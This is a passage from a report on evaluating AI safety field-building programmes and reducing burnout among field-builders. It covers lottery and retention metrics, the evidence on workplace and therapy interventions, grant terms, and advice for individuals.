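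A lottery would need about 330 people in each group to distinguish entry rates of 20 and 12 per cent. If a cut-off comparison needed 2.75 times as many, it would take about 910 per group, or eight MATS cohorts of 120. If it needed 9 times as many, it would take 2,970 per group, more fellows than all the research fellowships together expect to have in 2026.

Smaller studies can still test bold claims. If a fellowship's staff think it raises the share of people who enter the field from 40 to 70 per cent, a lottery with about 42 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large. Failing to detect it would be fairly good evidence against the claim.

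Pooling results across fellowships would make it practical to detect smaller effects with a lottery too. If 20 fellowships each held two draws a year, with 20 people entering each draw for ten places, they would have 400 winners and about 400 losers within a year. They would have to define success the same way, measure it after the same number of months and ask for the same consent. They would also need to share records, because somebody who loses one draw may get into another fellowship. Kairos is already building Talent Commons, a consent-based database of participants and job applicants, which could do much of this. The pooled result would show whether fellowships work on average, but not which ones work.

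Some applicants would find a lottery unfair, especially if they might have been the top choice. Restricting the lottery to borderline places removes that objection. One commenter on the audit suggested explaining the rules in advance and giving applicants who lose the draw a certificate saying they reached the final pool. Mentors might object more strongly, but a mentor who can't decide between two candidates for the last place gives up very little by tossing a coin.

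### Counting who stays

Most reports count people when they enter the field and never subtract those who leave. For example, someone who burns out and quits in the seventh month still counts as a success in BlueDot's six-month placement rate.

Suppose one fellowship places ten people, but five leave after six months. Another places seven, who all stay for at least three years. The first has more placements, but over three years its alumni do 17.5 years of work (5 × 3 + 5 × 0.5), while the second's do 21.

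A fellowship influences which jobs its alumni consider, how much they know about those jobs and whether they feel able to turn one down, even though it doesn't control how employers treat them. Funders also have good reason to care how long alumni last, even if the fellowship isn't to blame, because the funding is meant to pay for alumni's work rather than for the job offer.

Retention can also be a misleading measure of progress. People sometimes stay in jobs that harm them because leaving feels like a betrayal, and a programme that wanted a high retention rate could make this worse. Others leave for good reasons, such as a better use of their skills elsewhere. Follow-up surveys should therefore cover why people left and whether those who stayed could carry on at their present pace for another year. Someone outside the programme should collect the answers, because alumni may rely on its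 staff for references.

### What each method costs

These are rough estimates, assuming that it takes 15 minutes to look up each person.

| Method | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged indicators and forecasts | An afternoon at the start and a few hours at each review | Any group |
| Cohort follow-up, including retention | 25 hours for every 100 people at each date | Any group, though smaller ones may need help reaching rejected applicants |
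| Contribution analysis | A few hours for a simple case, weeks for a thorough one | A volunteer group for two or three cases, a large programme for more |
| Outside interviews | About two hours for each person | A paid programme, or two volunteer groups that interview each other's members |
| Cut-off comparison or lottery | Hundreds of applicants and at least 18 months of waiting | A very large programme, or a funder that pools several |
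| Historical case studies | Weeks of reading | A funder choosing a strategy for many years |

### One university group over three years

Suppose two volunteers run a new university group. Sixty students sign up for its introductory course, but ten can't attend because of timetable clashes. The other 50 start the course, and 38 finish it.

Before the first session, the organisers ask all 60 what they plan to do after university and whether the group may look them up later. They forecast that five of the 50 who start (10 per cent) will be working in AI safety three years later. They agree to stop or redesign the course if the number is zero or one. If their forecast is right, the chance of a result that low is about 3 per cent.

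A month after the course, 14 students have done something unprompted, compared with a forecast of 10. The organisers also reach nine of the 12 who dropped out. Four left because of exams, three because they already knew the material, and two because they felt that the group had made up its mind and didn't want to hear objections. The organisers add a session on the best arguments against their views.

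After a year, six students have done a research project, and outside researchers think four of the projects are useful. This is about what the two organisers expected, so they keep going. They then graduate and leave the records with their successors so that someone can do the third-year review.

At that review, the new organisers spend 15 hours looking up all 60 people. Five of the 50 who started the course have taken jobs in AI safety, and so has one of the ten who had a timetable clash. Both rates are 10 per cent, but the comparison shows almost nothing about the course's effect, because one person out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

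The organisers learn more from the five individual cases. Two of the five people already planned to work in AI safety when they signed up, and a third credits a career adviser they met before the course. The other two had planned different careers, and old emails show that an organiser introduced each of them to a mentor shortly before their first fellowship application. One of those two burned out and left the field after six months.

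The group could truthfully tell its funder that five alumni had gone into AI safety. A more useful report would add that four are still there, that the group probably changed two careers, and that one of those two people has since left. The course has passed the test its founders set, so the new organisers have reason to continue it. They also have reason to spend more time on introductions next year, since those seem to have mattered in both careers the group probably changed.

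If their funder supports 40 similar groups that keep the same records, it will have records of about 400 students who signed up but had a timetable clash. That would be enough to show whether courses like this one make a sizeable difference on average, which the group can't learn on its own. The comparison isn't perfect, because students with full timetables may differ in other ways.

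## What can organisations and funders do?

Common advice to employers is to reduce burnout by changing the job instead of teaching staff to cope with it. Trials with doctors give this advice some support, but newer reviews make the evidence look weaker. Nobody seems to have run such a trial with field-builders.

### Changing the job or helping the person

*Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) combined 20 comparisons, nearly all from randomised trials, covering 1,550 doctors in total. Twelve tested help for individual doctors, such as mindfulness courses, exercise programmes or communication training. The other eight tested changes employers made to the work.

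| Programme | Average exhaustion score (0 to 54) | Reduction in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | n/a |
| Individual help | 16.2 | 0.18 |
| Organisational change | 13.9 | 0.45 |

Changing doctors' work and helping them individually both reduced exhaustion a little, and changing the work seemed to help more. A reduction of 0.45 standard deviations means that a typical doctor whose work had changed was less exhausted than about 67 per cent of doctors whose work had not. A typical doctor who had individual help was less exhausted than about 57 per cent of those who had not.

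The difference between the two was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the studies differed in other ways that might explain it. Five of the eight organisational changes were simple adjustments to shifts or workload, such as two-week rotations in place of four-week ones. Some of the largest improvements came from a trial that changed communication and workflow in primary care clinics. Another of the eight, which gave doctors an hour of paid time every other week, mostly for discussion groups with some mindfulness, could almost as easily have counted as individual help.

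The best-known evidence against individual programmes is William Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024). It used a British survey of 46,336 workers in 233 organisations and found that people who had taken part in common wellbeing programmes were no better off than people who had not.

Fleming's earlier working paper, *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023), explains the method using a smaller sample of 27,919 workers. Fleming matched each participant with a colleague in the same organisation who had seemed about equally likely to take part, based on factors such as age, job level, working hours and existing mental health conditions. Nine types of programme, including mindfulness classes, coaching and wellbeing apps, had no reliable association with wellbeing. Wellbeing was slightly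 worse among people who had taken resilience or stress management training and slightly better among those who had volunteered through work.

The main objection is self-selection. If a course raises people's wellbeing by two points on a 35-point scale, but the people who sign up start two points below their colleagues, the two groups will score the same afterwards and the course will appear useless. The opposite bias could explain the result for volunteering, because happier people may be more likely to volunteer.

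Fleming tried to address this by comparing participants and non-participants who reported similar levels of work stress, and still found no clear benefit. This only partly answers the objection, because the stress question covered the same 12 months as the question about programmes, so a programme might already have changed how much stress someone reported. Fleming accepts that possible reverse causation seriously undermines any causal claim.

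Other researchers raised further objections in a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Larissa Bartlett, who designs and teaches mindfulness programmes, said the survey reduced participation to yes or no, so a few minutes with an app counted the same as a long group course. Adam Chekroud, co-founder of a company that connects employees with therapy, called the programmes in Fleming's study "not highly credible" and said that good recent data show benefits from workplace mental health programmes. The article mentions a study of 1,132 users of the company's service, 69.3 per cent of whom became less depressed. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have improved anyway. Fleming replied that controlled trials test programmes that are run unusually well, and that employers may not provide programmes of that quality.

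Fleming's results are decent evidence that an employer can't expect much from adding an app to its benefits. They are weak evidence about whether a good course would help people who want one, and they concern general wellbeing, not burnout.

### What newer studies add

*Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* (Jacob, Malaiyappan and colleagues, 2026) leans towards the opposite of Panagioti and colleagues' conclusion. It found 54 relevant studies, 39 of them on individual programmes and only seven on organisational change. It rated the evidence for mindfulness as moderately certain and the evidence for changing workflow or building trust as very uncertain.

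This doesn't mean that changing the work fails. Researchers can easily assign individual nurses to a mindfulness course at random, but they need many hospitals to test a new staffing system. Jacob and colleagues also counted a study as positive if it improved at least one main outcome, which is a lenient standard. They judged only seven of 40 randomised trials to have a low risk of bias. They give weight to two "rigorous" trials of combined programmes that found no benefit, but they rate one of those trials at high risk of bias in their own table.

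Boskma, van der Braak and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of organization-directed interventions on healthcare professionals' well-being*, reviewed 54 studies, all of organisational changes in hospitals. The results varied so much that they didn't calculate an average. Extra support from other people helped most consistently, while some changes seemed to do harm. For example, moderated meetings to solve problems at work were associated with lower job satisfaction. Employers shouldn't assume that a change is safe just because it targets the organisation.

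The word "organisational" also means different things to different reviewers. *Effectiveness of Organizational Interventions to Reduce Burnout in the Workplace* (Araújo, Bártolo and colleagues, 2026) counts mindfulness training, coaching and even personalised music as organisational because staff received them at work. One of the 11 studies it reviewed did change how teams managed their work, using a system for measuring and improving productivity in Swedish primary care. The system gave the 291 staff more control over their jobs but made no difference to their exhaustion.

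A sensible employer would probably address both the source of stress and people's experience of it. *Futureproofing the healthcare workforce in Europe* cites a large Cochrane review in which programmes that did both reduced stress the most, although the evidence was of low certainty.

### Shorter hours

The best evidence from outside hospitals concerns working time. Fan, Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees in six countries as their 141 organisations moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. The organisations first reorganised their work, for example to make it more efficient, and then tried the shorter week for six months. Burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a 1-to-5 scale, but it barely changed among 285 employees at 12 comparison companies.

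The organisations had volunteered, so they were probably keener on the idea than most, and employees who wanted to keep the four-day week had a reason to give favourable answers. According to Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, the researchers think they probably overestimated the drop in burnout. Fan had worried that people would cram five days' work into four and feel worse, but told Scientific American, in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, that this hadn't happened.

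Smaller reductions may help too. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* describes trials in Iceland that cut the working week from 40 hours to 35 or 36 for about 2,500 people, including staff at schools and social services. They reported less stress and a better balance between work and family. Many of them presumably dealt with other people's problems all day, which makes their work more like career advising than office work is.

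Results about hours and support seem most likely to carry over to field-building, since long hours and isolation are much the same in any job. Results about night shifts are less relevant. A hospital can also add someone to the rota, which a field-building organisation with three staff often can't do. None of these studies tested what happens when people no longer have to reapply for their own salary every year.

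### Inside a field-building organisation

An organisation should first find out which part of the job is wearing people down. A fellowship manager with 400 applications to read needs another reader or a shorter application form, and a mindfulness course would only take up more of their time. Researchers have tested this sort of change in small studies of doctors. *Toward better prevention of physician burnout* describes a US hospital that cut eight surgeons' continuous on-call duty from 24 hours to 12 and protected time for their academic work. Their exhaustion scores fell by 28 per cent over a year, though eight people are too few to prove much.

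Clear limits on a role reduce the emotional demands of being available to everyone. A career adviser's job description could say that they talk to students about careers, pass anyone in serious distress to a named person, and don't answer messages at night. If there is nobody to pass students to, the adviser will feel guilty about sending them away.

A competent manager can reduce overwork and confusion by ranking the week's tasks, saying which ones to drop, and noticing when somebody is volunteering for too much. The former organiser at Wisconsin describes what happened to a fellow student without such a manager. The student was helping to run the effective altruism and AI safety groups while taking six classes, and asked to be pushed harder. The organiser told him to be more serious about contacting professors. By the end of the semester, he had to take time away from organising and university.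 The organiser, who was also an overloaded student and had no management training, regrets having paid more attention to the student's potential than to the student himself. An experienced person outside the group might have told the student to drop something.

Community-health staff need a different kind of help, because they can't discuss their cases with friends. Two people can take turns receiving new complaints, so that each has some weeks without any. They should usually keep their existing cases, so that someone who has described being harassed doesn't have to start again with a stranger. An organisation with only one community-health staff member could arrange cover with another organisation, as long as complainants know who may see their information.

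They should also have supervision, which in caring professions means regular, confidential meetings with an experienced colleague to talk through difficult cases. The supervisor should preferably not be their line manager, because it is hard to admit to your boss that you handled something badly. Supervision restores some of the support they lose by keeping cases confidential. This fits Boskma and colleagues' finding about support, although that finding is uncertain.

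Peer groups are cheaper but less reliable. Some people in AI safety have suggested informal support circles, but Boskma and colleagues cite evidence that peer support for resilience can make people feel worse when no professional organises it. A working group might be a safer start. Someone from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people from different companies worked through the same technical and operational problems. The meetings weren't meant to provide emotional support, but they made this person feel less alone with the problems. Grantmakers or career advisers from several organisations could hold similar meetings.

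Leave only helps if people take it. An organisation can close for two weeks a year, so that nobody returns to a fortnight of messages from colleagues. It can also schedule days off after a retreat before announcing the retreat. With fixed dates, people who feel guilty about resting don't have to decide that they deserve it. But if the director answers emails throughout the break, staff will probably conclude that they should too.

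### Student groups

Student groups lose their leaders every few years even if nobody burns out. The Wisconsin organiser thinks a president in their last two years at university should treat finding and training successors as one of their main duties, and has heard of groups that closed because nobody did. The organiser aimed for the groups to run just as well without them by the end of the semester, and thinks the groups then ran better.

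If each leader has a 20 per cent chance of having to stop during the year, a group with two leaders has a 4 per cent chance of losing both (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20 per cent for a group with one. This assumes that their reasons for stopping are unrelated. Often they won't be, because exams come at the same time for everyone and the second leader inherits the first one's work. So a group also needs to decide in advance which activities it will cancel when someone leaves.

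An organiser at the University of Arizona said their group had tried to put its organisers' own interests first but had largely failed, because new members and the demands of organising kept taking priority. Funders could help by asking each group how many hours its organisers work and who would take over if they left tomorrow. Funders would have to make clear that a group won't lose its grant for answering honestly.

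### The terms of a grant

Organisers who apply for renewal four months before a one-year grant ends, and hear back in the last week, spend a third of the grant not knowing whether they will have a job. On a three-year grant, the same wait is a ninth of the grant.

Funders have good reason to prefer short grants, because they can stop paying for work that isn't going well. For example, if a funder supports ten groups on one-year grants of $60,000 each and decides after the first year that two aren't worth continuing, it can save $120,000 a year by not renewing them.

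| Terms | Further spending on the two weak groups |
|---|---|
| One-year grants | $0 |
| Three-year grants that the funder can't end early | $240,000 |
| Three-year grants with a yearly review and six months' notice | $60,000 |

The third option seems best. It costs a quarter as much as an unconditional three-year grant, and it gives the two groups' organisers six months to find other work. The other eight groups can sign leases and plan next year's course. In other occupations, job insecurity was only weakly linked to later exhaustion, so longer grants may not reduce burnout much. They would still save the time people spend reapplying.

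Because funding is insecure, the Barcelona community builder instead advises looking for other funders from the first day, since a group with one funder can be closed by that funder's decision at any time. This is good advice where other funders exist, but in AI safety one funder is far larger than the rest, and it may have to help by introducing its grantees to other donors.

Larger organisations should also pay for the candidate referrals and career conversations that they now get free from community builders, especially in countries where they have no staff. Five hours a month at $40 an hour would cost $2,400 a year. Paying by the hour would be better than paying per hire, because a fee per hire would tempt community builders to push people towards jobs that don't suit them. A written agreement would make clear that the work isn't an unofficial trial for a grant.

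### Feedback during a grant

A funder can hold a short call halfway through the grant to explain which evidence it will look at, what would make it decide against renewal, and what similar groups have tried. It may not know exactly what success looks like after eight months, and it should use the call to say where it is unsure. The Barcelona builder learned of the evaluator's doubts only after writing the report. The builder thinks clear feedback to one group would also be useful to organisers in other cities, so a funder could publish the general parts.

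The funder should limit the length of the report. Advice about how many hours to spend on it didn't work in Barcelona, but a two-page limit would be harder to ignore.

### If the venture fails

Some people who could start a field-building organisation worry that it isn't a real career and that they couldn't get back into research or policy if it failed. One commenter proposed that Coefficient Giving insure them. Anyone the funder had encouraged to start an organisation would receive 2,000 to 5,000 a month, presumably in dollars, for up to five years if they failed and couldn't find another decent job. The commenter thinks most people are wrong to worry about finding another job, so the funder would rarely pay for more than a few months.

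One person could receive at most $300,000 (60 months at $5,000), but the average could be much lower. Suppose the funder insures 20 people at $3,500 a month and ten of them fail. Eight find work after four months, which costs $112,000, and two never do, which costs $420,000. The total is $532,000, or $26,600 per person insured, and nearly four-fifths of it goes to the two who never find work. If the limit were one year instead of five, the total would fall to $196,000, and the eight who find work would still receive the same amount.

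A one-year guarantee therefore looks like the better offer, at least at first. It should also cover founders who close a struggling organisation voluntarily. Otherwise they would have a reason to keep going until the money ran out, when they may already be exhausted. The funder would have to define a decent job in advance, and some people would probably look for one less urgently. But the guarantee might persuade capable people to try the work, and would make it easier for them to stop.

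### Support that exists now

Kairos already advises and funds university groups, and other programmes train community builders more broadly. The Barcelona builder found such training useful up to a point, but thought knowing what a thriving community looks like was little help without the money and time to build one.

Help for individuals is easier to find. Rethink Wellbeing runs peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which are free because the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund pays for them. It planned to prioritise people in AI safety for a round starting in November 2026, and has considered offering the groups through employers as a staff benefit. Its operations lead says earlier rounds suggest the programme could add four to eight productive hours to a person's week. That would be a very large gain from a support group, and the organisation benefits from a high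 figure, so the estimate needs testing against a proper comparison group before anyone relies on it.

One online directory lists 80 therapists and coaches for people in effective altruism and related fields. A coach who has worked with this community for nearly five years has had only about a dozen inquiries from its members outside conferences, and concludes that there are enough professionals but people don't contact them. But someone in AI safety who had looked for a therapist didn't find the existing lists very helpful. There may be plenty of names but few who suit a particular person. If so, employers might do more good by paying for sessions and helping staff find a suitable therapist than by funding another list.

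The same person thinks, but isn't sure, that many AI safety organisations already provide good mental health benefits. Field-builders without an employer, such as student organisers and people on individual grants, may not get these benefits. They can ask for money for mental health support in their grant applications, and funders could invite such requests on the form, since few applicants will want to raise the subject first.

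### What it would cost

Employing a manager at $100,000 a year costs about as much as funding two and a half additional MATS fellows. Nobody can say with confidence which does more good, but a field that struggles to supervise its junior people probably gains more from the manager.

Lost output is a more serious worry for people who think the next few years will be decisive. Suppose a field-builder could work 50 hours a week and burn out after two years, or work 40 hours a week and last for three. The shorter week adds up to a fifth more work over three years, but a fifth less over two, so it is better if the period that matters is longer than two and a half years. The real break-even point is probably earlier, because an exhausted person does little useful work in their last few months and someone then has to train a replacement. So even fairly short timelines don't justify hours that people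 can't sustain, although they can justify a hard month before an important deadline.

Another objection is that stress and dedication have the same cause, since believing that the stakes are enormous makes people both anxious and hard-working. This is a good argument against trying to convince staff that their work matters less than they think, but a much weaker one against most of the measures here. For example, giving an organiser six months' notice of a funding decision removes one source of worry without making them less concerned about AI. The objection is strongest against changing what the field admires. If people stop gaining status by working all weekend, some will work less, including a few who could have kept up those hours without harm.

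A funder could test some of these changes by introducing them gradually. If it can't afford to give every group longer grants at once, it could randomly choose half the groups to get them first and compare the two halves' exhaustion scores a year later. It would need about 80 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Panagioti and colleagues found for organisational changes, and somewhat more if several people work in the same group. That is possible in a field with a few hundred paid field-builders. Detecting an effect as small as the one for individual help would take nearly 500 people in each half, probably more than the field has.

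## What can individuals do?

A field-builder who is struggling can get therapy, change their habits, adjust the job, or leave it. Therapy has the best evidence, mostly from studies of health workers and teachers. Most advice written for people in AI safety comes from experience or argument, and nobody seems to have tested it properly.

### Therapy and guided self-help

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. In newer "third-wave" versions, such as acceptance and commitment therapy, people spend less time disputing painful thoughts and more time letting them pass while getting on with what matters to them.

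Two reviews report effects on each of the three dimensions of burnout separately. *Effects of Third-Wave Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Healthcare Professionals' Burnout* covers health workers, and *The effects of mindfulness-based interventions on alleviating academic burnout in medical students* covers four small trials with 308 students. The table gives the average difference from a comparison group in standard deviations, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets.

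| Dimension | Third-wave CBT, health workers | Mindfulness, medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | 0.69 lower (0.14 to 1.24 lower) | 0.27 lower (0.03 to 0.50 lower) |
| Cynicism | 0.53 lower (0.08 to 0.98 lower) | 0.16 lower (0.38 lower to 0.07 higher) |
| Sense of achievement | 0.31 higher (0.32 lower to 0.94 higher) | 0.43 higher (0.20 to 0.66 higher) |

The 0.69 is probably too high. It would mean that a typical health worker who had the therapy was less exhausted than about 75 per cent of those who hadn't. The studies' results varied widely, and a method that gives large studies more weight put the effect at only 0.28, which would lower that share to about 61 per cent. The larger studies therefore tended to find smaller effects, which often means that the small ones overestimate the benefit.

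It is less clear whether therapy restores a sense of achievement. Therapy may have done little for the health workers' sense of achievement, but it improved the medical students'. *Interventions to Reduce Stress and Burnout among Teachers* describes a randomised trial in which eight weeks of group CBT improved all three dimensions of burnout among 62 teachers, and the improvement lasted six months. Teachers and students can see some of their results, though. A therapist can help field-builders stop dismissing everything they do, but can't tell them whether a retreat they ran last year worked.

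Online courses look promising. In *The effectiveness of online acceptance and commitment therapy-based interventions*, four of seven workplace studies found that burnout fell more with the therapy than in the comparison group. One of the other three compared the therapy with ordinary CBT, so its finding of no difference might mean that both worked.

CBT is a standard treatment for depression and anxiety disorders, but evidence about those conditions doesn't automatically apply to burnout, or vice versa. *The Effectiveness of Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy in Helping People on Sick Leave* found that CBT had small benefits for stress (0.12 standard deviations) and depression (0.18), and no clear benefit for anxiety. Baka and colleagues note that people diagnosed with burnout often also have a clinically significant mental disorder. Someone who is only worn out by work could reasonably start with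 an inexpensive online course, but someone who also feels low outside work should see a doctor first.

### Switching off from work

The psychologists Sabine Sonnentag and Charlotte Fritz distinguish four experiences that help people recover outside work: mentally switching off from the job, relaxing, getting better at something, and deciding for yourself how to spend the time. People who switch off more tend to be less exhausted. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and diaries, so this may be partly because exhausted people find it harder to stop thinking about work. Switching off is also harder for people with heavy workloads, who often need it most.

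An evening at a climbing wall could provide all four. Dinner with housemates who also work on AI may be relaxing, but it probably won't take anyone's mind off work.

Spencer Greenberg, who ran the survey in which 68 per cent had trouble switching off, gave 80,000 Hours advice that fits this research. People often scroll through social media because they need a rest, then feel no better. Greenberg suggests replacing the scrolling with something equally restful that they will be glad they did, such as walking the dog or phoning a friend. People usually make the mistake of replacing it with something productive, which doesn't give them the rest they need. Greenberg also recommends keeping every task in one trusted list. An organiser who has written down which emails are waiting, and when they will answer them, has less reason to go over them in bed.

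### Rethink Wellbeing's programme

Rethink Wellbeing's CBT Lab is the best-documented programme for people in and around effective altruism. Four to six participants meet online with a trained volunteer for 90 minutes a week, for eight weeks and again in week 12. Between sessions they read and practise third-wave CBT techniques. A clinical psychologist supervises the programme, which takes four to five hours a week. According to Rethink Wellbeing (2026), it is free apart from a deposit of $200, or under $50 for people in poorer countries or financial hardship. Participants get it back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

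The claim that the programme adds four to eight productive hours a week comes from asking participants about their work before and after. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains the higher figure, which is from 2024:

- Participants reported working 2.7 more hours a week.
- They rated themselves about 19 per cent more productive while working, which Rethink Wellbeing converted into 5.2 hours.
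- Together these make 7.9 hours.

The calculation covers 48 of the 59 people who started. Eight had dropped out and three hadn't completed the later survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average falls to about 6.4 hours (7.9 × 48 ÷ 59).

The conversion also implies that participants worked only about 27 hours a week (5.2 ÷ 0.19). About a third of past participants were students, and a student who filled in the first survey during the holidays and the last during term could appear to have gained hours just because of the timing. For a field-builder who already works 50 hours a week, another 2.7 hours might not be an improvement.

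There was no untreated control group. Rethink Wellbeing had planned a randomised trial for 2024, but the registration reproduced in Syfrah (2024) lets participants choose between versions of the programme. People tend to join such a programme when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better 12 weeks later anyway.

*Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) followed 218 participants over three years. Mental health and productivity improved moderately each year. In 2025, for example, the average score on a 24-point depression questionnaire fell from 8.6 to 6.2. Anxiety fell too, but the fall was statistically significant only in 2025.

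They also compared the standard version with one that had much less guidance. People in the second version attended about half their sessions, compared with 81 per cent in the standard one, yet their results weren't reliably worse. The workbook may account for most of the benefit. Much of the improvement might also have happened without either version, or the groups, of 57 and 43 people, might have been too small to show a difference. Kuhlmeier and colleagues, several of whom work with Rethink Wellbeing, call their findings preliminary and not causal, which is a fairer description than the title of Rethink Wellbeing's *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week*.

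The programme still seems worth trying. Twelve weeks at four to five hours a week comes to 48 to 60 hours, so a real gain of one hour a week would make up for that time in about a year. Similar therapy has worked in controlled studies, and participants may also feel better.

### When the danger seems real

A common CBT exercise is to weigh the evidence for a frightening thought. Suppose a friend hasn't replied to your message and you conclude that they no longer like you. You list the evidence on both sides, remember that they are always slow to reply, and feel better. This works because you hadn't examined the thought, and it was probably wrong.

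Someone who works in AI safety may have spent years examining the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they review that evidence with a therapist, they will probably reach the same conclusion and be just as frightened. They may also feel that the therapist doesn't believe them. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* gives the example of Bella, whose therapist treats her fear of advanced AI as irrational, and who becomes more anxious because even her therapist doesn't understand her.

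A therapist can help with fear about AI without deciding how dangerous AI is. The psychiatrist David Burns, who helped to popularise CBT, distinguishes in Feeling Good's *#469 Ask David* (2025) between healthy fear of a realistic danger, which needs no treatment, and problems such as panic attacks and phobias. Burns also has a thought experiment for people who suspect a therapist wants to remove all their fear, in which they choose where to set a dial that controls how much fear they feel. When Greenberg tried this with Rodriguez, who had been inclined to think constant fear was proportionate to the danger, Rodriguez wanted to turn the dial down a long way, but not to zero. The therapist and client can then agree on a goal even if they disagree about AI.

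Another approach is to accept that something terrible might happen. Greenberg compares this to the situation of a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve the odds with treatment. The patient can admit that death is likely and still go to every appointment, while denial might lead them to miss some.

Weighing the evidence can still help with beliefs related to the fear. A field-builder may be right about the risk from AI but wrong that taking a Sunday off makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely, or that their colleagues think they are a fraud. Greenberg also uses this method to argue that anyone certain humanity is doomed is overconfident.

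Finding a suitable therapist can be hard. A coach who works with people in AI safety argues in *Knowing too much alone* that clients can spend most of a session explaining the technology before they get to how they feel, though the coach acknowledges a professional interest in the matter. A client could send a one-page explanation beforehand. According to *Every EA should at least try coaching and/or therapy*, nearly all the coaches and therapists who know effective altruism offer a free first session. That session would be a good time to ask how they treat a fear they don't share.

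### Fear and guilt as motivation

Many people worry that they would work less without fear or guilt. Greenberg accepts that beating yourself up often produces results, but thinks it does a lot of psychological harm and may not work for long. Greenberg calls it "dirty fuel", a phrase from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on Greenberg's podcast. "Clean fuel" might be curiosity, enjoying a colleague's company or pleasure in getting better at something.

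Nobody can switch from one to the other overnight, so Greenberg suggests small experiments on tasks that don't matter much. An organiser who normally prepares a reading group out of fear of looking stupid could prepare one session around the question they find most interesting. If the session goes just as well, they have some evidence that they didn't need the fear.

Greenberg also breaks output into three factors:

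Value produced = hours × efficiency × importance of the task

People can achieve more by working longer, getting more done per hour or choosing more important tasks. Someone who cuts their week from 50 hours to 40 will get just as much done if they become 25 per cent more productive per hour, though they may not. Field-builders rarely know how important a task is, but they can usually name one that they would drop first.

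Defending rest only because it makes people productive risks making anyone who comes back from a holiday no more productive feel guilty about taking it. Greenberg prefers to admit that people care about several things for their own sake, including friends and family as well as reducing suffering. Rodriguez decided to have a child and had to grieve for the part of themselves that wanted to work 80-hour weeks. Admitting to several values is a more honest way to make such choices, although it won't persuade someone who believes that morality requires working those hours.

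### News, friends and a record of the work

Greenberg reads one general news story a day, chosen by a service. People who work on AI need more than that, but they can choose a few reliable sources and read them at a fixed time. Greenberg guesses that at least 97 per cent of checks of the news reveal no new danger. Most field-builders could test this made-up figure by noting for a week how often the news changed what they did.

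Asking a chatbot for reassurance can become the same habit. In the Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT*, a therapist who treats anxiety describes repeatedly asking an AI about keeping their son safe, then realising that the answers were feeding the anxiety. A field-builder who anxiously asks a model how long humanity has left is probably doing something similar.

Friends outside the field offer a break from the subject, and many respondents to Greenberg's survey recommended having such friends. They don't need to agree about AI to be sympathetic. It is easier for them to respond to "I have to think about something frightening all day and I'm not sleeping" than to an argument about when dangerous AI will arrive.

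A field-builder can also keep a record of work that hasn't shown results yet. For example, after introducing a student to a mentor, they can write down the date, what the student planned to do, and when to ask how it went. Twice a year, they follow up on the entries that are due, including the unpromising ones. The record gives them a finished task now and some feedback later. It can't show what would have happened without their help, and it may be discouraging, but it is better to know if three years of introductions have led nowhere.

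Hopelessness may need a different remedy. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* recommends choosing work you would enjoy even if it failed, spending a few minutes a day imagining that it succeeds, and seeking out more hopeful people. The first suggestion is the soundest, because choosing friends for their optimism could make someone's beliefs less accurate. For hopelessness that comes with depression, Greenberg suggests behavioural activation, a well-established treatment. The person lists things they used to enjoy, predicts how much they will enjoy each one, does it anyway, and compares the experience with the prediction. They usually enjoy it more than they expected.

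### Before taking a role

The main causes of strain suggest some practical tests for anyone considering a field-building job, but nobody has checked whether people who pass these tests burn out less.

| Test | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Savings | Enough to live on for six months |
| Second source of income | Part-time work, or another funder who has shown interest |
| Manager | A named person who meets you regularly and can cancel tasks |
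| Transferable skills | Two jobs outside AI safety that this one would help you get |
| End date | A date when you will leave unless you actively decide to stay |

Six months of expenses is a reasonable minimum for savings, because some MATS alumni were still unemployed five months after their funding ended. Someone who spends $2,500 a month would need $15,000. Those who don't have that, including many young people, could start part-time or stay enrolled at university. Failing one test isn't a reason to refuse a good job, but someone who fails all five is relying on a single funder's next decision for their income and career.

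The end date matters most for people who identify strongly with the cause. The person who spent two years trying to fix a job at an effective altruism organisation never reached a point where leaving was the default. It helps to tell a friend the date and what would have to be true for you to stay. A commenter on Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* recommends writing down your burnout risks and limits before starting, and showing them to your manager. Your manager will then know in advance about limits such as not answering messages on Saturdays.

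### Far from the hubs

People working on AI safety outside hubs such as the San Francisco Bay Area and London often have no colleagues nearby. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* reports on a 2024 survey in which 24 of 36 people said they often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected, and two more said they always did, for a total of 72 per cent. The sample is small, and without a similar survey in a hub, it can't show that distance is the cause.

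Another commenter on Hazell's post, who had returned to an ordinary job in Philadelphia, found it "a bit crazymaking" to think about AI safety with so little understanding from the people around them. They suggested starting a local group or, for people who couldn't do that and didn't work in the field, contacting their representatives every month or two and otherwise staying off social media. For someone with a remote job, a weekly call with a person in the same role elsewhere is probably more useful. The CBT Lab is also online and has had participants in more than 35 countries.

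Moving to a hub may not solve the problem. According to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?*, some of the Generator residents felt isolated even at Constellation. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was shocked on visits to the Bay Area by how hard it was to have a conversation about anything other than AI safety. People far from a hub at least have plenty of neighbours who would rather talk about other things.

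### Early signs and urgent ones

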